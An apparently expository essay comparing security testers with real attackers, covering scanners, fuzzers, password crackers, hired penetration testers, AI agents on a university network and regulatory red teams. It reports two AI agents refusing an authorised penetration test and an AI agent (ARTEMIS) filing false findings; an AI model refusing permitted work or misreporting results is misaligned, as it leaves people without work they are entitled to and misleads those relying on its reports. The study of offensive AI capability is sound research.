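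The match was weaker when Bau and colleagues measured detection. They ran the scanners on old versions of Drupal, phpBB2 and WordPress, three popular programs whose flaws were already public. The scanners did well on information leaks, decently on cross-site scripting and SQL injection, and poorly on cross-channel scripting, even though it was one of the four leading categories. Bau and colleagues suspected that vendors had written too few tests for cross-channel scripting. The scanners had a disproportionate number of tests for information leaks, perhaps because those tests are easier to write.

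Bau and colleagues then built their own site with about 90 vulnerabilities. The scanners were good at detecting textbook versions of an attack but worse at detecting novel ones. They also did poorly on stored attacks, in which the site saves malicious input that does damage later, on another page. None of the scanners detected a program on the login page that recorded the visitor's keystrokes. The researchers wondered whether this was because many customers buy scanners to meet the payment-card industry's security standard, which did not require the check.

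A tester can therefore look representative when compared by category and still be a poor guide to attackers, who don't limit themselves to textbook versions of a vulnerability or to what a standard requires. Combining the scanners would have helped a little, since none ranked in the top three in every category.

These experiments are old, and web technology has changed a great deal since. Khalil (2018), in *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest*, returned to the subject with open-source scanners, and her title suggests that she was no more impressed. A broader comparison came from Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* They tested OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code that clinics around the world use, in four ways:

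- Systematic manual testing: people wrote test cases from an OWASP security standard and then carried them out.
- Exploratory manual testing: people attacked the system freely, relying on their knowledge and on what they had just seen.
- Dynamic tools: two programs attacked the running system automatically, as Doupé's scanners did.
- Static tools: two programs searched the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

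Static tools found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testers found more severe ones. Each of the four techniques also found vulnerabilities that the others missed. Much of the data came from assignments in a graduate course on software security, so the participants weren't elite attackers.

The study repeated work that Austin and colleagues had published in 2011 and 2013 on smaller systems, each under 500,000 lines. They too had found that static tools produced the longest list of vulnerabilities and that no technique made the others redundant. However, Austin and colleagues found that automated tools turned up more vulnerabilities per hour than people did, while Elder and colleagues found that people did as well or better. The larger size of OpenMRS may partly explain the difference, but it is hard to be sure when the newer study tested only one system and the earlier work only three.

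Unlike WackoPicko, OpenMRS has an unknown number of flaws, so Elder and colleagues can't tell how many all four techniques missed. They can show that each technique misses flaws the others catch, and they expect that further techniques would find more.

### Code coverage and bugs found

People who compare fuzzers often use code coverage as a proxy, assuming that a fuzzer that covers more code will find more bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this assumption with ten fuzzers and 24 programs. They ran each fuzzer on each program twenty times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, and two engineers removed the remaining duplicates by hand, leaving 235.

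Coverage and bugs found rose together during a campaign, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.91 for a given fuzzer and program, where 1 would mean that they always rose in step. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs found, the two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one with higher coverage found fewer bugs in typically 10% to 20% of programs.

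These findings are compatible. Children's heights and vocabularies both increase as they grow up, but the tallest child in a class may not have the largest vocabulary.

A tester who stops fuzzing when coverage levels off may miss many bugs. Each campaign began with files that already exercised much of the program, and the fuzzers reached most of their final coverage within 15 minutes. After that, small gains in coverage accompanied large increases in the number of bugs found. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study of random testing by Wei and colleagues, in which more than half the bugs turned up while coverage rose from 90% to 94%. A fuzzer can reach code long before it triggers a flaw there, such as the web server's division by zero. If a tester counts only branches as species, the estimated discovery probability can therefore fall towards zero while the fuzzer is still finding flaws.

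Some of the experiment's tests found no bugs. Böhme and colleagues had picked program versions that were unusually buggy according to Google's OSS-Fuzz service. By their account, seven of the 24 programs contained bugs that none of the ten fuzzers found in 200 day-long campaigns per program. The fuzzers chose inputs differently, but they all entered a program through the same test code, started from the same files and used AddressSanitizer to detect errors, so their results are weaker evidence than those of ten independent tools would be.

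Madadi, Lee and colleagues reanalysed most of this data in *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026) and found that a problem attributed to coverage had a different cause. They randomly split the programs into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and measured how well the rankings agreed, repeating this for thousands of splits.

| What they compared across the two halves | Agreement, FuzzBench data | Agreement, Magma data |
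|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, the platform Böhme and colleagues used for their experiment, a fuzzer's coverage on half of the programs predicted its bug count on the other half better than its bug count on the first half did. Bugs are so sparse that a few lucky finds can change the ranking. Noise in the bug counts may therefore be much of the reason Böhme and colleagues found only moderate agreement between coverage and bugs.

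When each FuzzBench bug ranking was based on a single program, the correlation between rankings was 0.07, close to chance. Which fuzzer is stronger depends heavily on the program, so a fuzzer's success on one product is little help in predicting whether a rival fuzzer would do better on the next. Coverage is a somewhat better predictor of relative performance, but all of these correlations compare fuzzers only with other fuzzers, which search in broadly similar ways, and not with people.

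### Planted bugs

A benchmark with known bugs avoids some of this noise, because researchers can check exactly which bugs a tool found. The three main ways to get such bugs are to write them by hand, as Doupé and colleagues did, to make small automatic changes to working code, and to put back bugs that developers have fixed. Magma takes the last approach, with 138 old bugs put back into recent versions of nine programs.

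*FIXREVERTER* (2022) describes a tool that combines the last two. The tool starts from a pattern that programmers commonly use to fix a bug, such as a check added before a risky operation. It then finds places in a program that fit the pattern, analyses whether removing the fix there would matter, and if so removes it. Unlike a random change, the result resembles a mistake that a programmer could have made.

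It is largely unknown whether bugs from any of these sources behave like the ones still hidden in real software. Böhme and colleagues avoided planted bugs partly because earlier studies disagreed about how representative they are. Old bugs put back into new code are real, but they are a biased sample because all of them have already been found. If fuzzers found most of them, a benchmark of old bugs will tend to favour fuzzers. Such a benchmark also can't include the kinds of bug that no one has yet learned to look for, and we would learn the most from those about an attacker who searches differently.

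Magma places a check beside each bug to record when a run reaches the faulty code and when it meets the conditions that trigger the bug. This separates unreached bugs from untriggered ones, which is useful to fuzzer designers. But each check is written for a known bug, and a real tester has no such oracle, so a fuzzer can get credit for triggering a bug that it would have missed in ordinary use.

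### Password crackers and hired experts

A study of passwords comes closest to testing whether automated attacks predict what skilled people would do. Stolen passwords are usually scrambled into what are known as hashes. Thieves guess a password, scramble it the same way and see whether the result matches. Companies and researchers estimate a password's strength by running a cracking tool and counting the guesses it needs. Until 2015, nobody had compared these counts with professionals' results.

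*Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) compared four automated methods with analysts hired from KoreLogic, a security firm that recovers passwords for large companies and runs a well-known cracking contest. Two of the methods, the popular tools John the Ripper and Hashcat, take lists of words and leaked passwords and apply rules to them, such as adding digits or swapping "a" for "@". The other two, which came from academic research, learn from leaked passwords which patterns are common and try the most likely guesses first.

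The clearest results come from 3,000 passwords of at least eight characters that had to mix lower-case letters, capitals, digits and symbols.

| Attacker | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| Hashcat, default rules | About 2% |
| John the Ripper, default rules | Under 3% |
| John the Ripper, expanded rules | 29% |
| Hashcat, an expert user's rules | 30% |
| Four tuned methods pooled | Over 40% |
| Hired experts | 44% |

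A company that ran either tool with its default settings would have concluded that about 97% of these passwords were safe, although the experts could guess nearly half of them. Many published studies had relied on default settings, which in this experiment understated the experts' success by a factor of 15 or more. Tuning the tools closed most of the gap, and pooling results closed nearly all of what remained.

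The attackers made different numbers of guesses. The default tools ran out of rules, while the experts made over 100 trillion guesses and the pooled figure stops at about 10 trillion. The pooled figure is also based on whichever method needed the fewest guesses for each password, so someone who ran all four could need up to four times as many. A fourfold difference matters little on a scale that runs into the trillions.

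For passwords of at least 12 characters and three character types, all four automated methods were ahead of the experts until after 10 trillion guesses, so a shorter comparison would have ranked the experts last. An analyst then studied the passwords already cracked and wrote new rules, and the share of passwords the experts had cracked rose sharply to about a third.

To find out where the experts' advantage came from, Ur and colleagues had them attack another 4,239 passwords under restrictions. Taking away the firm's private rules reduced their success far more than taking away its private word lists, and letting an analyst write new rules partway through increased it by another large amount. The experts mostly ran the same kinds of tool as everyone else, but they added knowledge about how people choose passwords and the ability to learn from their first successes.

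Pooling helped because the methods missed different passwords. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st attempt, but one of the academic methods never guessed it. That method splits a password wherever the type of character changes, so it breaks the word into "P", "@", "ssw", "0" and "rd". It was much better at other passwords that John the Ripper never guessed. In each of the three harder sets, about 28% of the cracked passwords were cracked by only one tool.

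The methods still missed many of the same passwords. If Hashcat's successes had been independent of John the Ripper's, the two together would have guessed about 50% of the passwords (1 − 0.70 × 0.71), more than all four methods guessed combined.

### Why pooling works for passwords

Pooling the results of several tools works unusually well for password cracking. The oracle is perfect because a guess either matches the hash or does not, so no correct guess goes undetected. Every tool can also try any string of characters, whereas web testing can miss a page that the crawler never reaches or an administrator's area that the client has put out of bounds. A tool therefore misses a password only when it does not guess it in time, which makes every miss an untriggered one. Because the tools differ mainly in the order of their guesses, a second tool with a different order can find passwords that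 the first did not reach in time.

Like the tools, the hired experts could only guess passwords. They could guess in a cleverer order, but they couldn't trick a user into revealing a password or steal one from a browser, as a real thief might. The experiment therefore excluded methods that distinguish many attackers from testers. Its result supports using pooled tools as a stand-in only for an expert who is also limited to guessing, and even that support rests on one firm and on passwords that volunteers had mostly created for research.

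Pooling scanners helped much less on WackoPicko. The best scanner found six flaws, and all eleven together found eight. They missed the others because none modeled what a coupon was for or who had paid for a picture. Another scanner with the same limitation would add nothing, however different its search. The students found the missed flaws without unusual skill because they understood what a photo shop is supposed to do.

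This suggests checking why the tools are likely to miss exploits before spending money on more of them. Several well-tuned tools may come close to a skilled attacker if the likely misses come from the order or variety of the search. But a pool of tools that share an oracle, an entry point or a set of restrictions has the same weakness as each tool alone. For example, ten exploit-finders that rely on one judge will all miss an objective exploit that the judge classifies as honest work.

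### Successive AI models on the same targets

Researchers can now use language models to repeat this kind of experiment with testers that differ mainly in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported running successive models on the same open-source projects, which fuzzers had already tested. The models worked from about 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic graded the results on five tiers of severity.

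A graded scale gives forecasters more information than a count of complete successes. A model that causes only a minor crash has still reached faulty code and triggered the fault, and a later model may be able to do more with it. A count of complete successes would score the earlier model the same as one that found nothing.

An all-or-nothing score can change sharply from one model to the next. When Anthropic had two models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, the earlier model produced 2 and the later one 181.

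Two successes are statistically compatible with a long-run average of up to about seven per round of testing, so a defender who had seen only the first figure would have expected a handful more from another round with the same model. At that model's rate, 181 successes would have taken about 90 rounds. A defender who assumed a future attacker would use the same model with a bigger budget could have judged the danger remote, but the actual change was in the model.

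The weaker model's two successes showed that exploits were possible, but not how often a better model would succeed. With an average of two, the weaker model could easily have produced none, which would have left the defender without that warning.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and chose the targets and the scoring. It has a commercial interest in showing that a new model is much more capable than the last. Outsiders would need to repeat the comparison before anyone could treat the size of the jump as established or assume a similar jump on other tasks.

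## Studies of hired testers and of the attackers they stand in for

On WackoPicko, students found almost twice as many flaws as eleven scanners combined, so a company has good reason to hire people as well as run tools. But hired testers stand in for attackers, and the two differ in so many ways that comparing them directly is harder than comparing testers with each other. If two professionals with the same instructions find different flaws, neither can be a close guide to what a criminal would find.

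### Ten professionals on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to each attack the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. Each tester received a student-level account, a virtual machine loaded with standard attack tools, and $2,000. The researchers asked for at least ten hours of work and recorded the testers' screens and commands. On paper, the university was not an easy target, because it scanned for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

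The testers submitted 71 reports. Of these, 69 were valid, and they covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Each tester had between 3 and 13 valid findings.

Eight of the ten testers took control of Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely, which required no password. Six found a flaw in iDRAC, a Dell device for managing servers, which in most of their reports still accepted the factory username and password. The testers' other findings overlapped very little. The TinyPilot and iDRAC flaws account for 14 of the 69 valid reports, which leaves 55 for the other 47 flaws. At most eight of those 47 can have been reported more than once, so at least 39 of the 49 flaws were reported only once.

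Two testers, P1 and P4, had 13 valid findings each, more than anyone else. Judging by the titles in the published list, they had none in common. P1 had the highest overall score, but P1's list does not include the TinyPilot flaw that eight others found. If the university had hired only P1 and fixed everything P1 reported, its Windows machines would still have been open to anyone who could reach the TinyPilot device.

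All ten testers found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access. One tester's success was therefore good evidence that the next tester would also get in, but little evidence of how they would do it.

The formula for unseen species gives a rough estimate of how many flaws all ten testers missed. If 39 flaws were found once and eight were found twice, the estimate is 39² / (2 × 8), or about 95 more. It would be higher if fewer flaws were found twice. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the testers were not random samplers and the count depends on how the researchers distinguished one flaw from another. Even so, the estimate suggests that ten professionals working ten hours each found fewer than half of the flaws that similar testers could have found.

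The size of the network explains some of this. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines in ten hours, so two testers may have looked in different places. Testers' findings overlap more on a single application. In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard* (2021), student teams working independently recorded over 450 vulnerabilities, of which 191 were distinct. That is about 2.4 reports per flaw, compared with 1.4 for the professionals, although some of the students' reports were false alarms.

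Lin and colleagues also scored the testers. They gave each flaw points for how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit, and how severe it was, with severity worth from 1 point (informational) to 8 (critical). A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got the detection and severity points, minus a fifth of the exploit points. For example, the default iDRAC password was worth 3 points for detection, 3 for exploitation and 8 for severity. A tester who logged in with it earned 14 points, and one who only confirmed it earned 10.4.

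P4 had the highest severity total but came fourth overall. Judging by the published numbers, this is because P4 exploited only two or three of the 13 flaws. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weight given to exploitation. The researchers deliberately rewarded difficulty, and said that this departs from standard practice, which favours easily exploitable flaws. Their score is probably a better measure of skill than of danger. For example, the TinyPilot flaw earned the minimum for difficulty but would be very useful to an intruder.

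### AI agents on the same network

The researchers ran AI agents on the same network, including their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers tested two versions. A1 used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and A2 used a mixture of models from several companies. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

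| Tester | Reports | Valid | Total score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, the top-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS A2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| P2, the next professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS A1 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| P7, the lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 | About $60 |

The $60 is the average pay of an American penetration tester, not what these testers earned. The study's abstract reports that ARTEMIS came second overall and that some versions cost $18 an hour, but these results belong to different versions. A2 came second and cost about as much as a person, while the cheaper A1 came seventh, ahead of half the professionals. At these rates, ten hours of A1 cost about $30 per valid finding and ten hours of A2 about $66. Neither figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times or the member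 of the university's IT staff who monitored the network.

Three of the existing agents found nothing, although every one of the professionals broke into the same network. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still mapping the network. ARTEMIS used some of the same underlying models without any refusals, so the lack of findings came from how the developers had packaged the models, not from the network being secure.

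ARTEMIS also reported more flaws that weren't there. Seven of its 22 reports were false or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case it reported a successful login with a default password because the server had returned the code for success. The login had failed and the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

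The agents and the people missed different things. ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces, so it overlooked the TinyPilot flaw and reported some minor configuration errors on the same device. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old iDRAC server that none of the professionals got into. The professionals gave up when their browsers refused to open the server's page because of its outdated encryption, while ARTEMIS was working from the command line and could tell its tool to ignore the problem. P2 also noticed a vulnerable directory server in scan results but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could send a sub-agent to investigate as soon as it found something interesting.

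Lin and colleagues then picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave A1 hints of varying detail. A1 found each flaw at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS was limited mainly by its ability to recognise vulnerabilities, and less by its ability to exploit them. If so, a tester could exploit more flaws after a tip than it reports. Real attackers sometimes get tips, such as from a disgruntled employee or a stolen document.

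The comparison has several weaknesses. Ten people are too few for firm statistics, and P1 had studied the network from outside before the timed test began. The researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how P2 had attacked the same network, which may have given their agents an advantage that no human tester had. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

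Each version of ARTEMIS also ran only once. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that a single run of such an agent is rarely representative, because small early variations can send it down a different path. They recommend running an agent several times on the same target and counting the distinct flaws found across all runs, as well as averaging the scores. An agent that does moderately well each time but finds different flaws may be more useful than one that keeps finding the same ones. Most of the team work for the security firm Ethiack, but their argument does not depend on whose agent is better. It applies equally to an exploit-finder that has run once and found nothing.

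### Thirty reviewers and one application

The doctoral dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities* describes an experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed the source code of the same small content management system, which had seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven. Overall effectiveness was low and varied widely between reviewers.

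Neither experience nor education predicted which reviewers would do well, yet clients mostly choose testers by their experience and qualifications. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may have come from how sure they needed to be before reporting something.

The number of reviewers an owner needs depends on more than the average success rate. Suppose each reviewer finds a third of the flaws on average. If every flaw is equally easy to spot and the reviewers work independently, ten reviewers will together find about 98% of them:

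1 − (2/3)^10 ≈ 0.98

But suppose half the flaws are easy, so that each reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting any one of them, and the other half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still about a third. Ten reviewers would find nearly all the easy flaws but only about 40% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The owner would need about 45 reviewers to find 90% of the hard flaws.

The university network looks more like the second case, with a couple of flaws that most people found and dozens that only one person found. An owner can judge how many flaws remain by how often testers find the same ones, as with a fuzzer's discoveries. Most clients hire only one team, so they never see how much different teams' findings overlap.

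What testers find also depends on what the client asks for. In an experiment with 150 code reviewers, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. All the reviewers were given code containing the flaw, and many seem to have missed it because they were looking for something else.

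### Why similar testers find different flaws

In 2018, Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people, a mix of testers who examine software before its release and independent hackers who examine it afterwards. Both groups described much the same process. They gathered information, worked out how the program operated, looked for places where an outsider could supply input, tried inputs there, and judged whether the results revealed a vulnerability. The groups got different results largely because their experience had taught them about different kinds of flaw.

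Testers also specialise according to what their clients want. Happe and Cito interviewed twelve security professionals for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023). One key finding, as summarised in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), is that security researchers concentrate on discovering new vulnerabilities, while penetration testers spend most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure configurations. The default passwords, outdated software and anonymous access in the reports from the university network fit this description. Such a test is a reasonable guide to an intruder who uses known methods, but it provides much less information about one with a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it.

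Testers must also decide where to spend their time, and this choice can matter more than skill. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues studied this choice in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*. Twelve staff of US Cyber Command, most with little hacking experience, worked in two balanced teams of six and looked for bugs in an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers.

Each team spent one week working depth-first, studying two important programs closely, and another working breadth-first. In the breadth-first week, team members could choose from about 1,000 programs, and their leader encouraged them to drop any that looked likely to take more than two hours. One team began with depth and the other with breadth. In both weeks the teams mainly wrote harnesses, which are pieces of code that connect a program to a fuzzer. Afterwards the researchers ran each harness three times, for 24 hours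 each time, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs found in each of the three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

The same people found about eleven times as many bugs when they worked breadth-first. They built about five times as many harnesses, and each exposed roughly twice as many bugs. The bugs were also more varied and more relevant to security. They found flaws that let an input write outside its allotted memory, which are often the most useful to an attacker, only in the breadth-first weeks.

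One objection is that 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and that the two were harder to analyse than most. Nosco and colleagues agree, and reply that this is why breadth-first search works better. Their argument is convincing for someone who can attack any program, but not for a client who needs to know whether one particular program is safe. The team leaders were also investigators in the study and favoured the breadth-first strategy, though they say they tried not to let this preference influence them.

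Luck also affects how many bugs a test finds. Team A's 42 breadth-first harnesses exposed 23 bugs in one run and 40 in another, and only the fuzzer's random choices differed between the runs. If identical tests can differ by that much, some of the difference between two human testers' results is also due to luck.

### How testers differ from adversaries

Many of the differences between a tester and an adversary come from the tester's contract. The university study included the usual restrictions and some that the researchers added.

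| | The ten professionals | An adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten hours within four days (most commercial tests last one to two weeks) | As long as the target seems worth it |
| Scope | Twelve listed subnets | Also suppliers, home computers and neighbouring networks |
| Permission to do harm | No deleting data, no shutting down services, no deceiving staff | Whatever serves the purpose |
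| Choice of target | The researchers chose it | Free to go wherever is easiest |
| Incentive | A flat fee | Money, intelligence or disruption, and only if the attack succeeds |

The restrictions matter because they rule out methods that attackers use heavily. Lin and colleagues write that most real breaches involve reusing stolen passwords, chaining misconfigurations, tricking people by email, or exploiting unpatched software. The ten professionals could try most of these, but they could not trick people by email, so they could not test whether university staff would give their passwords to a convincing stranger.

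Some differences favour the tester. The professionals started with a valid account. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. A real intruder would have had to obtain an account and avoid notice. A test can therefore overstate the danger from some kinds of attacker and understate it from others.

Choice of target works differently from the other restrictions, because giving the tester more time does not help with it. Nosco and colleagues describe the expected profit from looking for a vulnerability as

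P = (L × V) − (T × S)

where L is the likelihood of success, V the value of success, T the time it takes and S the skill it requires. An adversary can compare this figure across thousands of organisations and attack where it is highest. A hired tester has to stay with the client even when the figure is negative. A tester may therefore fail to break into a bank's website, and be right that it is well built, while an adversary gets the same customer data from a small supplier that nobody tested.

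Incentives affect the reports as well as the attacks. An adversary needs only one route that works and has no reason to write down the others, while a tester's client wants a list of weaknesses. Participants in the university study had instructions to document even minor findings, and P1's 13 findings included weak encryption settings and a directory listing that few intruders would bother with. When a tester's list doesn't match an adversary's route, their different goals may be the reason.

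### What official red teams have reported

A red team imitates an adversary to test an organisation's defences. The US Defense Department has used red teams on its own weapons and networks for many years, and the office that oversees its operational tests publishes an annual summary. In January 2015 the office reported that nearly every weapons programme it had tested in the previous fiscal year had significant vulnerabilities, including misconfigured, unpatched and outdated software. It thought determined adversaries could probably gain a foothold in most of the department's networks.

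The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed several years of these tests in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It found that testers using relatively simple tools had taken control of systems, largely unnoticed. One two-person team gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control within a day. The office also warned that the known vulnerabilities were probably only a fraction of the total, because the department had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover the full range of threats.

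These reports show that the gap between tester and adversary matters when the testers fail. If two people with simple tools can take over a weapon system in a day, a foreign intelligence service presumably can too. But a failed attempt would show only that the system can resist two people with simple tools for a day, and an intelligence service could commit hundreds of people for several years.

The reports also show that a programme may not act on a correct prediction. In one case the auditors described, the programme had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment. An intruder could later have used one of the other 19, as the testers had predicted, because the programme had not fixed them.

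### Attack potential

One way to deal with the gap is to state what kind of attacker a product has resisted. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as firewalls and smart cards, does this with a measure called attack potential. The evaluator scores each attack on five things the attack requires. The standard's general table is below (smart cards have their own).

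| What the attack requires | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | A layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Secrets that very few people hold: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of purpose-built equipment: 9 |

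The evaluation then goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer chooses the level of attacker that the product should resist. The levels are basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high.
2. The evaluator lists possible vulnerabilities, using public sources and the product's documentation. At higher levels the evaluator also studies the design and source code.
3. The evaluator works out how an attack on each one would go, adds up its points, and tries the attacks that fall within reach of the chosen attacker.
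4. If an attack works and costs no more than the chosen attacker could manage, the product fails. If it costs more, the evaluator records it as a residual vulnerability and the product can still pass.

Suppose an attack on a firewall takes one expert three weeks (4 points for time and 6 for expertise). It also requires restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and an ordinary computer (0), for a total of 14. Attacks that score 14 to 19 points require a moderate attacker, so the firewall could still earn a certificate for resisting enhanced-basic attackers, whose limit is 13.

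This is much more informative than a bare pass. A buyer who expects criminals with a few weeks to spare can look for a product that resists them, without guessing what the evaluator meant by "secure". But the points apply only to attacks that the evaluator thought of, so in practice the certificate means that a trained evaluator searched and found no attack below the required score. If the evaluator missed a simple attack worth 5 points, the product will still be certified as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers.

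Point ratings also go out of date. If somebody publishes the firewall attack as a ready-made program, a layman can run it in an afternoon, and its rating falls from 14 points to 1. Better tools have a similar effect. If an AI agent could do the expert's three weeks of work in a day, with no expert present, the same attack would rate 4 points. An attacker well below the certified level could then break the unchanged firewall.

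### Threat-led tests of banks

Financial regulators instead ask testers to copy particular adversaries. The Bank of England introduced CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions that regulators select to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years.

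A test under TIBER-EU runs roughly like this:

1. A small control team inside the bank picks the functions that the bank cannot do without, such as payments, and agrees the scope with the regulator. The bank's defenders do not know that a test is coming.
2. A threat intelligence firm studies which groups attack banks of this kind and how they operate, then writes scenarios based on them.
3. A red team carries out the scenarios on the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, using methods like those of the groups it is copying.
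4. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that it can go on to test the defences further in.
5. Afterwards the red team and the defenders go through the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix what went wrong.

This closes several of the gaps in the university study. The test lasts for months, the defenders behave as they would on an ordinary day, and the red team may deceive staff if the scenario calls for it. The leg-up is particularly useful because an ordinary test that fails at the first barrier provides no information about the second. With a leg-up, the bank also learns what would happen if a more skilled intruder got past the first.

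The red team still can't do real damage to a bank's live systems, and some government attackers would spend longer than twelve weeks. The scenarios are also based on attacks that somebody has already detected and described, so they represent known adversaries well but leave out those who have changed methods or have never been caught. Like other covert tests, a threat-led test may miss many flaws.

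Tests of AI systems often lack this preparation. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. The papers on AI red teams did not report a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client would agree on the rules and the threat to imitate. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow from conventional ones by adopting formal rules of engagement and imitating realistic adversaries. They also point out that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI model or in the ordinary software around it. None of the conventional red teams in the review had attacked an AI component.

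### Whether either approach predicts attacks better

No published study appears to have tested whether certified products or threat-tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks than comparable ones, or whether those attacks follow the routes that testers found. The case for both approaches rests mainly on their design. A test that resembles an attack may predict it better, but the university study gives some reason for caution. Its ten professionals were far more like each other than like criminals, yet the others missed most of what any one of them found.

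A fair comparison would be difficult. Regulators choose the most important banks for threat-led tests, and these banks also attract the most capable attackers, so they might suffer more attacks than other banks even if the tests worked well. Banks also fix the weaknesses that testers find, so investigators can't see whether attackers would have used them. It would be better to check each attack that a bank later detected against the earlier test. Investigators could then record whether the red team had found the same weakness, had tried that route and failed, or had never tried it.

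Regulators hold many of the records this would require, but they keep the test reports confidential because criminals could also use a list of a bank's weaknesses. Regulators could publish totals without naming any bank. Until somebody does, the best available evidence on whether attackers find the same flaws as testers comes from less realistic settings, where researchers can count how often two parties independently discover the same vulnerability.

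## Field records of fuzzing, rediscovery and exploited flaws

To count shared discoveries, researchers need a long record of what at least one side has found. One of the largest public records for automated testing comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run for open-source projects since 2016. A project's developers write fuzz targets, harnesses like those the Cyber Command teams wrote. Google rebuilds the project every day from its latest code, runs coverage-guided fuzzers on it and files a report on each new bug. Only the developers can see the report at first. It becomes public 30 days after a fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first.

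Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the OSS-Fuzz service had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects after five months. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects, according to its documentation. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues counted 1,311 projects in September 2025 in *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

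### Which bugs the fuzzers find

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, sorted 23,907 bugs from 316 projects by the type of error in each report. The bugs date from May 2016 to October 2020.

| Type of error | Share of bugs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, running out of memory and other failures that stop the program | 52% | The program becomes unavailable |
| Integer overflows, failed internal checks, division by zero and similar | 23% | Often only a wrong result or a crash |
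| Reading memory that the program should not read | 14% | Secrets leak |
| Writing past the end of a buffer | 2% | An attacker may take control |

More than half of these bugs would mostly let an attacker crash or stall a program. Writes past a buffer, which are more dangerous, made up only 2% of the total, but that was still 438 bugs in widely used software.

Like other fuzzers, OSS-Fuzz has an oracle that misses flaws such as a program showing one customer another customer's files. Most of its reports describe crashes, memory errors or exhausted resources, though in its first few months it also found an arithmetic mistake in the encryption library OpenSSL.

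In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) examined whether fuzzers find the kinds of flaw that projects have had to announce publicly. Of 18,794 OSS-Fuzz bugs from projects with published vulnerabilities, only 9.2% matched the type of a published vulnerability in the same project. They concluded that fuzzers are far from comprehensive.

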